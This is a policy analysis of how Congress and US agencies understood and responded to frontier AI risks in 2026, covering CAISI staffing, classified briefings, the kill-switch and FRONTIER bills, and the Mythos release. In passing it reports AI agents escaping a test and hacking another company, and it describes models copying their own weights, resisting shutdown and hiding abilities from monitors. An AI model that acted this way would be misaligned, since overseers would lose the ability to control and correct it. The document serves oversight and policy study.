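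Most of the speakers were academics, but the evening guests included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both companies would lose money if Congress slowed AI development. The university has an interest too. Its hosts told the staff, perhaps rightly, that lasting American leadership requires sustained investment in academic research. These interests don't make the teaching unreliable, but an aide whose only training was this course would have heard more from people who build or study AI than from people who want to stop it.

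Members can get the opposite view elsewhere. IANS reported that in early December the Democrats on the House China committee held their own hearing with three outside experts. One was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The others were Ben Angel Chang of the Center for American Continuity and Janet Egan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Witnesses give their opinions in public, where other experts can dispute them, while a fellow's advice to a senator is usually private.

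### Experts who work for the executive

The executive branch has many more specialists than Congress, but fewer people testing frontier models than its size suggests. CAISI, which does this testing, had 20 to 30 full-time employees in early 2026, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026). GAO's science team is much larger, though CAISI's staff all work on AI. Mahmood, whose think tank supports Trump, calls CAISI the government's densest concentration of AI talent.

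CAISI had received $30 million since its founding in 2024 and had no regular annual budget. Britain had committed more than $330 million to its own institute. Testing takes a lot of expensive computing power, so a unit with little money has to choose which models and dangers to examine. Mahmood wanted Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year, but he had no partisan reason to make Trump's government look weak.

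CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026) recounted that Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, then ran CAISI as well. Technical staff can keep testing without a permanent director, but they have no leader of their own to argue for them when the White House decides which agency should be in charge.

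Pay makes it hard to hire more people. Mahmood puts the 2025 pay limit at $195,200 a year for most federal employees and $250,600 for a small number of senior posts. The median software engineer at leading AI companies earned more than $500,000. Specialists who join the government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost them more than the lower salary does.

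The government also risked losing AI specialists it already had. President Biden's hiring drive had brought in 250 of them by October 2024. In February 2025 the new administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025). Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, so dismissing them was especially likely to remove newly recruited AI specialists. Frazier argues that Trump's own plans needed NIST's experts, and that NIST mainly carries out policies set by others, whereas supporters of the cuts could argue that cautious officials would have slowed AI development.

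By June 2026, CISA, which defends civilian federal networks, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The June executive order nevertheless gave it the added tasks of helping to build the classified cyber benchmark, speeding up repairs across the civilian agencies, and helping hospitals and utilities get defensive tools. Treasury shares the work on the benchmark, but Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would do this or how many people they had.

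The NSA has a much stronger technical staff. Horizon describes its cyber specialists as one of the strongest groups of experts in government, though the agency keeps the size of its AI Security Center secret. The center helps CAISI with evaluations and supplies experts to a new project on running commercial AI safely on the most highly classified systems. These specialists are very well qualified to judge whether a model can break into a network. They may be less prepared to judge whether a model is behaving well only because it can tell it is being tested, since that problem is newer and has less to do with hacking.

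Outside these few offices, many federal employees know little about AI. Fewer than 15,000 people registered for the government's AI course for purchasing staff in 2024, while the Pentagon alone employs 186,000 people in procurement. Computing hardware is also scarce. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East obtained 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work, and its chief data officer thought no other part of the department had as much computing power on its classified networks. Companies were building data centres with tens of thousands of the same chips. Even with cleared experts and a model to test, the government can lack a classified computer powerful enough to run the tests.

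The main effort to fix the shortage of technical staff is Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025. The office plans to hire technologists in cohorts of 1,000, for one or two years each, and put teams of 30 to 40 in most large agencies under managers from private companies. Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that some people will accept lower pay for a short time. In June Trump told the same office to create a reserve of vetted outside experts for national security agencies to call on.

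These programmes are a sensible way to get skilled people quickly. But if Tech Force fellows take as long to learn the job as Curlee estimates NSC staff do, many will leave soon after they become useful. Most large agencies also need programmers for ordinary software, so 1,000 recruits could add very few people who can test a frontier model. As with congressional fellows, someone who plans to return to an AI company in a year may be reluctant to recommend anything that would hurt it. Mahmood would go further and let some reservists keep their private jobs while working for the government up to 130 days a year.

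The executive branch therefore has more expertise than Congress, but that expertise is concentrated in a few places. A cabinet secretary who has to decide about a model within days may know no more about it than a senator does, but can call someone who has tested it.

### Who sees the models and the results

| Evidence | Executive branch | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Models before public release | CAISI and the NSA can test some of them directly | Some members and staff have watched demonstrations |
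| Scores on the classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the test, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold | Committees can ask for a classified briefing |
| Companies' accounts of escapes and break-ins | Companies are to report early to the president's AI task force | Members have written to companies after the news became public |
| Intelligence on Chinese AI | The intelligence agencies collect and analyse it | Some committees receive classified briefings |

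AI companies briefed Congress soon after Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on April 17 that Susie Wiles planned to sound out Dario Amodei about the model. Within a week, OpenAI and Anthropic had each given House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). OpenAI said it held several other briefings that week for committees in both chambers.

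At a closed session, a Department of Homeland Security research centre also showed members of the same committee what happens when someone removes a model's safeguards and how extremists were turning to such models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's executives gave the committee a private briefing on Mythos in May, which included a live demonstration.

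By then the NSA had Mythos and was testing it, according to unnamed people in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Testing a model provides evidence that watching a demonstration can't. If a model finds a serious flaw in one attempt out of 20, its maker can honestly show that one success, and the audience won't see how often it fails. A tester can run the model a thousand times, reword the instructions and look at the failures to learn how often the danger would appear and whether a small change would make it worse.

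A demonstration can also lead an audience towards a conclusion that suits the presenter. After the May briefing, a committee aide told CyberScoop that it "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. That may well be the right policy, because defenders need good tools, but it would also bring Anthropic more government business. CAISI's staff could have told members what the demonstration left out, but committee Democrats responded by asking the same company, Anthropic, for a classified briefing.

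Security rules can keep members of Congress from getting their aides' help with classified evidence. Members can see classified material because they hold office, but their aides need clearances, and many don't have the highest ones. A representative may therefore hear the result of a classified test without the aide who knows what to ask about it, and then be unable to discuss the details with that aide afterward.

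Members on the relevant committees have much better access to the evidence, and they don't always want to keep it within the spy agencies. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for the NSA to lack the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted the Commerce Department involved. That would help Congress, because CAISI, which is part of Commerce, has published some of its findings where any aide can read them. Khanna complained in his August letter that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, but in July CAISI and its British counterpart had released a joint assessment of the hacking risks of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

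The larger problem is that legislators often can't find out how the executive reaches its decisions. On August 3, Warner and fellow Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials about that summer's restrictions on Anthropic's models. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), they asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risk, what standards they use and whether a company can appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that a company can repair and an ability too dangerous to release.

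These were informed questions. An isolated jailbreak might call for a new filter, but a dangerous ability remains in the model even after its developer blocks one way of reaching it. The senators also knew that the company that OpenAI's agents broke into had used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests. They understood the problem with blunt safeguards, yet they had to ask who in their own government was in charge. They wanted an answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

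The companies have also told Congress less than they have told the executive branch, at least about their unfinished work. AI companies reportedly warned the NSA and CAISI privately about their progress towards breaking encryption. By contrast, Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the 29 House Democrats who questioned OpenAI in August were asking about escapes the company had already announced. A company has good reasons to share a security problem with an agency that can help fix it and to be more careful with politicians who may quote it on television. The company can also decide how much to answer when members have no power to call a hearing.

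Committee majorities do better, especially on China. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models, with a classified annex. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees drew on classified briefings as well as hearings. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor also briefed them on how they used the models. The committees found that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. So a determined committee can collect classified evidence and use it to make a technical argument. The subject probably helped, because the majority and the White House broadly agree on China.

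### Khanna's request for two assessments

On September 28, 2026, according to Targeted News Service, Ro Khanna wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to ask for two formal intelligence assessments. IANS reported that one would examine how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, and the other how Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks, including misalignment and the use of AI to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

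The request about China calls for ordinary intelligence work, although the subject is unusual. Chinese officials have warned publicly about losing control of AI. They may be sincere, or they may hope to persuade the United States to slow down. Spies could find out what these officials say in private and whether the government has paid for research on the problem. Someone with technical training would then have to judge whether the officials understood the danger or were repeating a phrase. The answer would be very useful to Khanna, because the treaty he wants depends on China having its own reasons to comply.

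The request about America's own readiness is harder to assign to an agency. An answer would have to cover whether a company could shut down a model that had copied itself to other people's computers, which officials could order data centres to disconnect, and how long that would take. AI companies, cloud providers, CISA and the FBI hold much of this information, whereas Clayton's office monitors foreign AI. Khanna may have written to Clayton because no other official was responsible for assessing US readiness either.

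Clayton may also be short of people to write the assessments. Formal assessments usually come from the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who combine the agencies' views. In July, House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) cited public reports of cuts and reassignments among the council's career analysts. Before Clayton's confirmation, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, asked him whether he would restore the council from its "present depleted staffing levels". Bennet also asked him to bring back the Strategic Futures Group, which had studied long-term changes in technology until Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished it.

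In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), Clayton promised to review the council but did not promise to revive it. He also promised to give Congress "the best possible intelligence" so that adversaries could not use advanced AI against the country. That arguably covers Khanna's question about China, but it does not cover an American system that escapes its makers' control, since no adversary is involved.

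Six days after Khanna's letter, Trump put Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). The appointment gave Clayton the authority to gather information from the whole government, which should make the assessment of American readiness easier to produce. But he would also be judging preparations he is now responsible for, and if they were poor, he would have to report his own failure to a Democratic critic of the president.

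Clayton does not appear to have replied publicly by early December. His silence is weak evidence about his views, because such an assessment takes months, would probably be secret, and is not something he has a general duty to write for a committee's senior minority member. If Khanna becomes chairman in January, he could call hearings and issue subpoenas. Congress could also require the assessments by law. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a measure to make the agencies promptly share their analysis of adversaries' AI with Congress, but the measure would again leave out an American model that nobody could control.

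On misuse, Congress mostly lacks access to the evidence. If Clayton sent both assessments and every benchmark score, the intelligence committees' current staff could understand most of the material on hacking, and the committees could hire a few more specialists for far less than the government spends on testing. More fellows or boot camps won't fix the lack of access, because aides can't evaluate test results that the executive branch won't share.

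For both branches, the main problem with loss of control is that they know too little about it. Congress and the executive each have few people who could judge whether a model is hiding what it can do, and CAISI's couple of dozen employees have other dangers to test for. The classified files may not contain a good answer to Khanna's question about American readiness. A chairman could use a subpoena to find out, but someone in the government would still have to do the research.

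## What the bills show about legislators' understanding

A bill has to be more specific than a speech or a question at a hearing, because its sponsor must define which AI systems are dangerous, decide what counts as harm and give somebody the power to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, early December 2026) compares three demanding proposals, none of which Congress has passed: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

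Bills on catastrophic risk are a small part of the legislation on AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) mentions dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, and many have nothing to do with catastrophe. One bill in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, targets the use of AI to impersonate people for fraud. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The seven proposals below bear most directly on catastrophic risk.

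| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Main danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D); introduced September 2025 | Loss of control and misuse | Compulsory Energy Department testing |
| Great American AI Act (GAAIA) | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D); discussion draft, June 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Published safety plans, outside audits and preemption of state laws |
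| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026; Trahan later revised it | Misuse and loss of control | Outside verification and a power to block models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) and Moran (R); introduced July 2026 | Loss of control | Shutdown capability and emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent) and Casar (D); introduced September 2026 | Superintelligence | A ban and a pause in advanced development |
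| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D) and Maloy (R); discussion draft | Loss of control and recursive self-improvement | Federal safety standards, with government testers inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D); announced December 3, 2026 | Dangerous frontier models | Approval before release |

### What the sponsors want to prevent

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill before Anthropic revealed Mythos and before the test escapes of 2026. It would bar developers from releasing models trained with more than 10^26 calculations unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill names both loss of control and scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers. It would also have the department propose options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely to arrive.

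The two senators had therefore put their names to a fairly complete list of dangers well before most of their colleagues were discussing them. A week after Jacob Coxon's warning, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Jay Obernolte and Trahan started with a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opened with rules for frontier models. Developers with revenues above $500 million would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk and issue a safety report before deploying a new model. Private organisations with a CAISI licence would have audited them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

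In return, the companies would have got a three-year block on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good.

On July 23 the two sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, praises them for getting from a 269-page draft to a bill in seven weeks. According to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the new version would override a narrower group of state laws, those on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Many Democrats still objected. Trahan's later revision would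 leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not signed on to it, but the two are still talking. They seem to disagree about overriding state laws, so his not signing on is weak evidence that he has stopped worrying about catastrophe.

Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia went further in the SAFE AI Act. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Under the later draft, government staff inside the companies would test a model before the company used it, even internally. Internal use matters because a company could use an unreleased model to design the next one, and a regulator who looked only at public releases would miss it.

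The draft also directly addresses recursive self-improvement. CAISI could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. They also point out that most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, which is its biggest flaw. The Commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but companies might have built several newer models by the time the ordinary safeguards began.

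Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and independent organisations would do the verification. His announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, called frontier development the most advanced and most dangerous kind. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) wrote that he had heard about an existential threat from AI for years but was "far from an expert". He liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, a sensible remedy for a legislator who knows he cannot check the companies' claims himself.

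Two smaller bills address problems that the larger ones mostly leave alone. Schiff and Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who called the contest with China a moral race, proposed letting AI companies agree among themselves to delay a high-risk model if they first gave written notice, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). This would reduce the competitive pressure that makes self-regulation hard, and Banks's support shows that even a senator who prioritizes competition with China can back a delay if companies choose it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how much AI research the models do themselves and let federal testers ask companies how much of that work no human had reviewed, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

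### What counts as catastrophic in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have contributed by helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

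A model that taught a terrorist to make a virus would clearly qualify if enough people were at risk. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it was not a catastrophe on this definition. But the bill has a second category, the critical safety incident, which includes "loss of control" of a model whether or not anyone suffers harm. What OpenAI's agents did would probably count. The bill's list of definitions doesn't define that phrase, though, so a company might argue that it had kept control because it could still switch the agents off.

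The single-incident rule leaves a larger gap. If criminals used a model to run 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. Recursive self-improvement doesn't meet the definition either, unless it creates a foreseeable risk of one of the listed disasters.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows how the definitions changed between the June draft and the July text. The July text added a single-incident rule and included models that deceive their developers in its list of safety incidents. Much of its wording closely follows SB 53, a 2025 California law, so the definition is partly evidence of what California's drafters understood.

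The bill also requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives through better medicine but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so on a simple calculation the model passes. If the accident would instead cause human extinction, killing eight billion people, a one in a million chance gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives and the model fails. At one in 100 million, the expected loss is 80 lives and the model passes. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so for the worst dangers the result would depend on whose guess the verifier accepted.

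The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, again with a threshold of 10^26 calculations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, which looks like a technical mistake. They are supposed to consider improvements in efficiency when they raise it, but such improvements let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with less computing power, which would be a reason to lower it.

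### What a kill switch would have to do

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill days after a frontier model "went rogue to hack another AI company", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described it. The draft is dated July 13, ten days earlier, so they had probably settled on the idea before the news broke.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A laboratory that trained a very capable model but sold nothing would therefore not be covered until officials updated the definitions.

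The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, undermines a shutdown mechanism or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The examples are good because officials can check for each behaviour before it causes any deaths.

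But the definition leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Without an exception like this, companies would have to report every deliberate attempt to provoke bad behaviour, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and they might run fewer of them. However, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped, so the exception might cover the escape. Under the bill, red-teaming must happen in a controlled environment, so officials could say that the exception ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

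In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu gave unauthorised hacks of other companies as his reason for passing the bill that year. A lawyer could argue that the bill's exception excludes his main example. Adding a sentence that ends the exception when a system reaches computers outside the test would fix this.

A developer can easily switch off a model that runs only on its own machines by stopping the programs that run it and cutting off its users. The bill requires companies to be able to do both. Officials must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving a customer to an earlier version. These steps would help a hospital that had come to depend on the model.

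Shutting down a model gets much harder once a copy of its weights is somewhere else. A thief might have taken them, or the model might have copied itself to a rented server. Someone would then have to find the copy and get the server's owner to shut it down. The drafters knew that a model might get hold of its own weights, since they listed that possibility, but the switch they required works only on systems the company runs or can cut off. The switch also could not recall a model that the public had already downloaded. An agent may also leave ordinary programs on computers it has broken into, and these would keep running after the model stopped.

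A good switch also has to work when the model resists shutdown. The company would need to practise using the switch and keep it on machines the model can't change, which is difficult if the model writes much of the company's code. The bill requires neither. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding rules through CISA within 90 days and, within 180 days, to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the rules before they saw the standards. CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff, would have to write both.

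The sponsors' description of the bill doesn't quite match its text. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the secretary could order a shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the text, the secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Hiding an ability from monitors counts as an incident, so the government would not have to wait for deaths, but it could not act on a worrying test result alone. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is a long time if a model is spreading. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

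### Banning something nobody has built

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The ban needs to cover precursors because one limited to finished superintelligence might come too late to enforce. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would ban models people already use.

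The objection is plausible, because regulators can only test for traits that appear before superintelligence does, and some of those traits have already appeared. Any list that included escaping from a test or attacking computers without permission would have covered OpenAI's agents in July. The ban could cover most of the leading models if one bad episode were enough to make a model illegal, but it might cover none of them yet if a model had to show the trait reliably and at a high level.

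Supporters of the bill can reasonably answer that covering some existing systems is part of its purpose, since they also want to pause advanced development. But many voters who like the idea of banning superintelligence probably don't expect to lose access to a chatbot.

Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would give regulators something more definite to look for, because they could check whether humans still direct and review a company's research, but it doesn't rebut the magazine's argument about the original bill. Regulators would also still have to decide how much help from AI is too much, since companies already use models to write code.

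### How far a bill reveals its sponsor's mind

Members seldom write legislation alone. Their staff work out the details, lawyers employed by Congress put them into legal language, and outside groups often supply ideas or whole drafts. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has written a draft statute with its own definition of frontier AI research. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private verifiers, an idea the non-profit Fathom has long promoted. Capitol Releases quotes Fathom's co-founder, Andrew Freedman, endorsing the bill and praising "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

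Companies also draft bills for lawmakers. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to them. Anthropic said the bill would make developers test their strongest models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A member of Congress who introduced this technically fluent draft might not notice the weaknesses Hashim describes.

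A careful definition in a bill shows only that somebody involved understood the subject. Both the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill, for example, distinguish deception that testers deliberately provoke from deception in ordinary use. Whoever wrote those clauses knew how safety experiments work, but that doesn't show that all six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could explain why the distinction matters.

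A sponsor may also know more than a bill shows. In 2025 Moran asked one of the best questions in Congress about AI that does its own research, yet the kill switch bill has no provision on recursive self-improvement. He may have thought a shutdown rule was easier to pass. Sponsors also introduce bills they know will fail, to get attention or to have something to give up in a negotiation. Sanders and Casar can influence the debate even if Congress never votes on their ban, and if the ban is an opening demand, it doesn't reliably show what they would accept.

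How members develop a bill over time is better evidence of their understanding. Beyer, who had spent years studying machine learning, released an outline in November and asked experts to criticise it before his group settled on the bill's wording. Maloy said she supported it because companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. That explains her choice of remedy, but it doesn't explain loss of control. The Republican case for the FRONTIER Act had a different emphasis. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a single sentence in which Obernolte mentions catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and keeping America in the lead.

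The bills are decent evidence of which dangers legislators' offices have heard about, but much weaker evidence of how many members could defend the details. By December 2026, the bills covered misuse, loss of control and automated AI research, a wider range of risks than the cyber tests in the June executive order.

### A select committee on AI

Some members would rather have a joint or select committee learn the subject for the rest of Congress. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular purpose, while a joint committee has members from both chambers. Either could hire engineers, get them security clearances and keep them on the subject for years, which would help with the shortages of staff and evidence in most offices.

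Hawley and Blumenthal would give the main job to the Energy Department, Lieu and Moran to Homeland Security, and most of the others to Commerce. Different committees oversee each department, which complicates the usual objection that AI already belongs to other committees. The chairs of those committees will not easily give up a popular subject. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders were annoyed with Trahan merely for proposing the FRONTIER Act without going through them.

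Congress could avoid that fight by creating a committee that investigates but cannot approve bills. The House China committee works this way and has done much to inform members, but it has to persuade other committees to act on its findings, as an AI committee would. Congress gave more power to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could approve legislation. That committee lasted from 1946 to 1977 and built up great expertise, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry it was supposed to watch.

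An investigating committee still seems worth having, provided other members don't use it as an excuse not to learn about AI themselves. The anonymous senior Democrat who wanted to leave the learning to such a committee was partly right, because no legislator can master every subject. But anyone who decides whether an AI bill gets a hearing needs to know enough to tell when specialists disagree and why.

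### What changes in January 2027

Bills that have not become law expire when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to committees with Democratic chairs. Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, and in October she published a framework calling for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts. The framework doesn't mention preempting state laws. Republican bills that would do so therefore have much worse prospects than in the summer.

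Democrats can't pass a law alone, though. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats, with 54 seats, would need at least six Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber. Based on the early election count, and if everyone votes, that means 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

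Preemption will probably be the hardest issue. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said there would be no compromise with Cantwell unless she got serious about overriding state laws on frontier models. Some conservatives also oppose preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter" when GAAIA appeared. One possible deal would override state rules only where a federal rule is at least as strong, but the companies would gain less from that.

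Among the stronger proposals, the kill switch may have the best chance of becoming law. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported one for models that "go rogue". The LessWrong count had placed him among the members who believed in AGI but were not clearly worried about safety. Compulsory incident reports also look possible, since the companies already accept voluntary versions, as does a permanent legal basis for CAISI, which GAAIA's Republican sponsor proposed. A licence requirement for every frontier model is less likely while Trump is president. Hashim and colleagues note that it would largely write his administration's current practice into law, but he would have to accept limits on his officials' discretion as well as on the companies.

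## How Congress, the White House and the agencies responded to the same events of 2026

This section compares how Congress and the executive branch responded to three events of 2026: Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos in April, OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Everyone in Washington could read about each event on the day it became public, so the responses are a fairer basis for comparison than bills, which the president and the agencies don't introduce.

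The table counts the days from each public announcement.

| Event | Congress | President and senior officials | Security and testing agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reveals Mythos, April 7 | Members question experts at a House roundtable after 9 days; 35 members write to the national cyber director after 36 | The Treasury secretary calls in bank heads the same day; Trump signs an executive order after 56 | CAISI announces new testing agreements after 28 days |
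| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in, July 21 | Two members introduce a kill switch bill after 2 days; 51 House Democrats have written to the companies by day 21 | Trump's science adviser has had a briefing by day 2; AI companies sign an accord that covers unintended hacking after 70 | The FBI declines to comment by day 2 |
| Coxon announces his resignation, September 8 | Members call for a ban and a special session after 1 day; the Speaker rejects emergency action after 5 | Trump has cited the danger of losing the race by day 3, and posts that AI needs only a strong president after 6 | None in the main press accounts |

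These numbers should be read with care because the responses took very different amounts of work. A senator can call for a ban quickly, while an executive order needs the agreement of several departments.

### Mythos

Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Some had survived years of human review. The model could also write programs that exploited flaws, either singly or in combination. For example, one flaw might let an attacker run a program inside a browser, and another might let that program take over the computer. People with no security training could use Mythos to find serious flaws, and more than 99 percent of those it had found still had no fix. Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public.

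Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks. Officials also reportedly held calls with the heads of technology and cyber security companies, and Axios described Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as leading the response. Two weeks after the announcement, however, CISA still had no access to Mythos, and at the end of April the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use it. Each new user adds a way for a model to leak, and unauthorised people had already reached Mythos through an outside supplier. But software companies without access had to wait for others to find the security flaws in their products.

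Congress had less information to work with, because members could read Anthropic's claims and attend briefings but could not test the model. In May, Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing. A person who attended told CyberScoop that members of both parties focused on keeping America's lead in computing power, and that they also asked whether the government was using Mythos and where CISA stood.

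The best evidence of what legislators understood is a letter that 35 House members sent to Cairncross on May 13 (full text in Office of Representative Latta, *AI discovered vulnerability coordination letter*, 2026). Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, signed first, joined by 18 other Republicans and 16 Democrats. The signers included John Moolenaar and Ro Khanna of the China committee, and the sponsors of most of the later House bills on catastrophic risk.

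The members saw that finding flaws had become much easier than fixing them. They wanted a plan for handling the large number of reports they expected, including who would receive them, remove duplicates and decide which flaws to fix first. They asked the government to encourage AI companies to give free or cheap access to maintainers of open-source software, much of which large companies use but don't pay for. They also wanted rules on which discoveries to publish and which to share only with the people fixing them.

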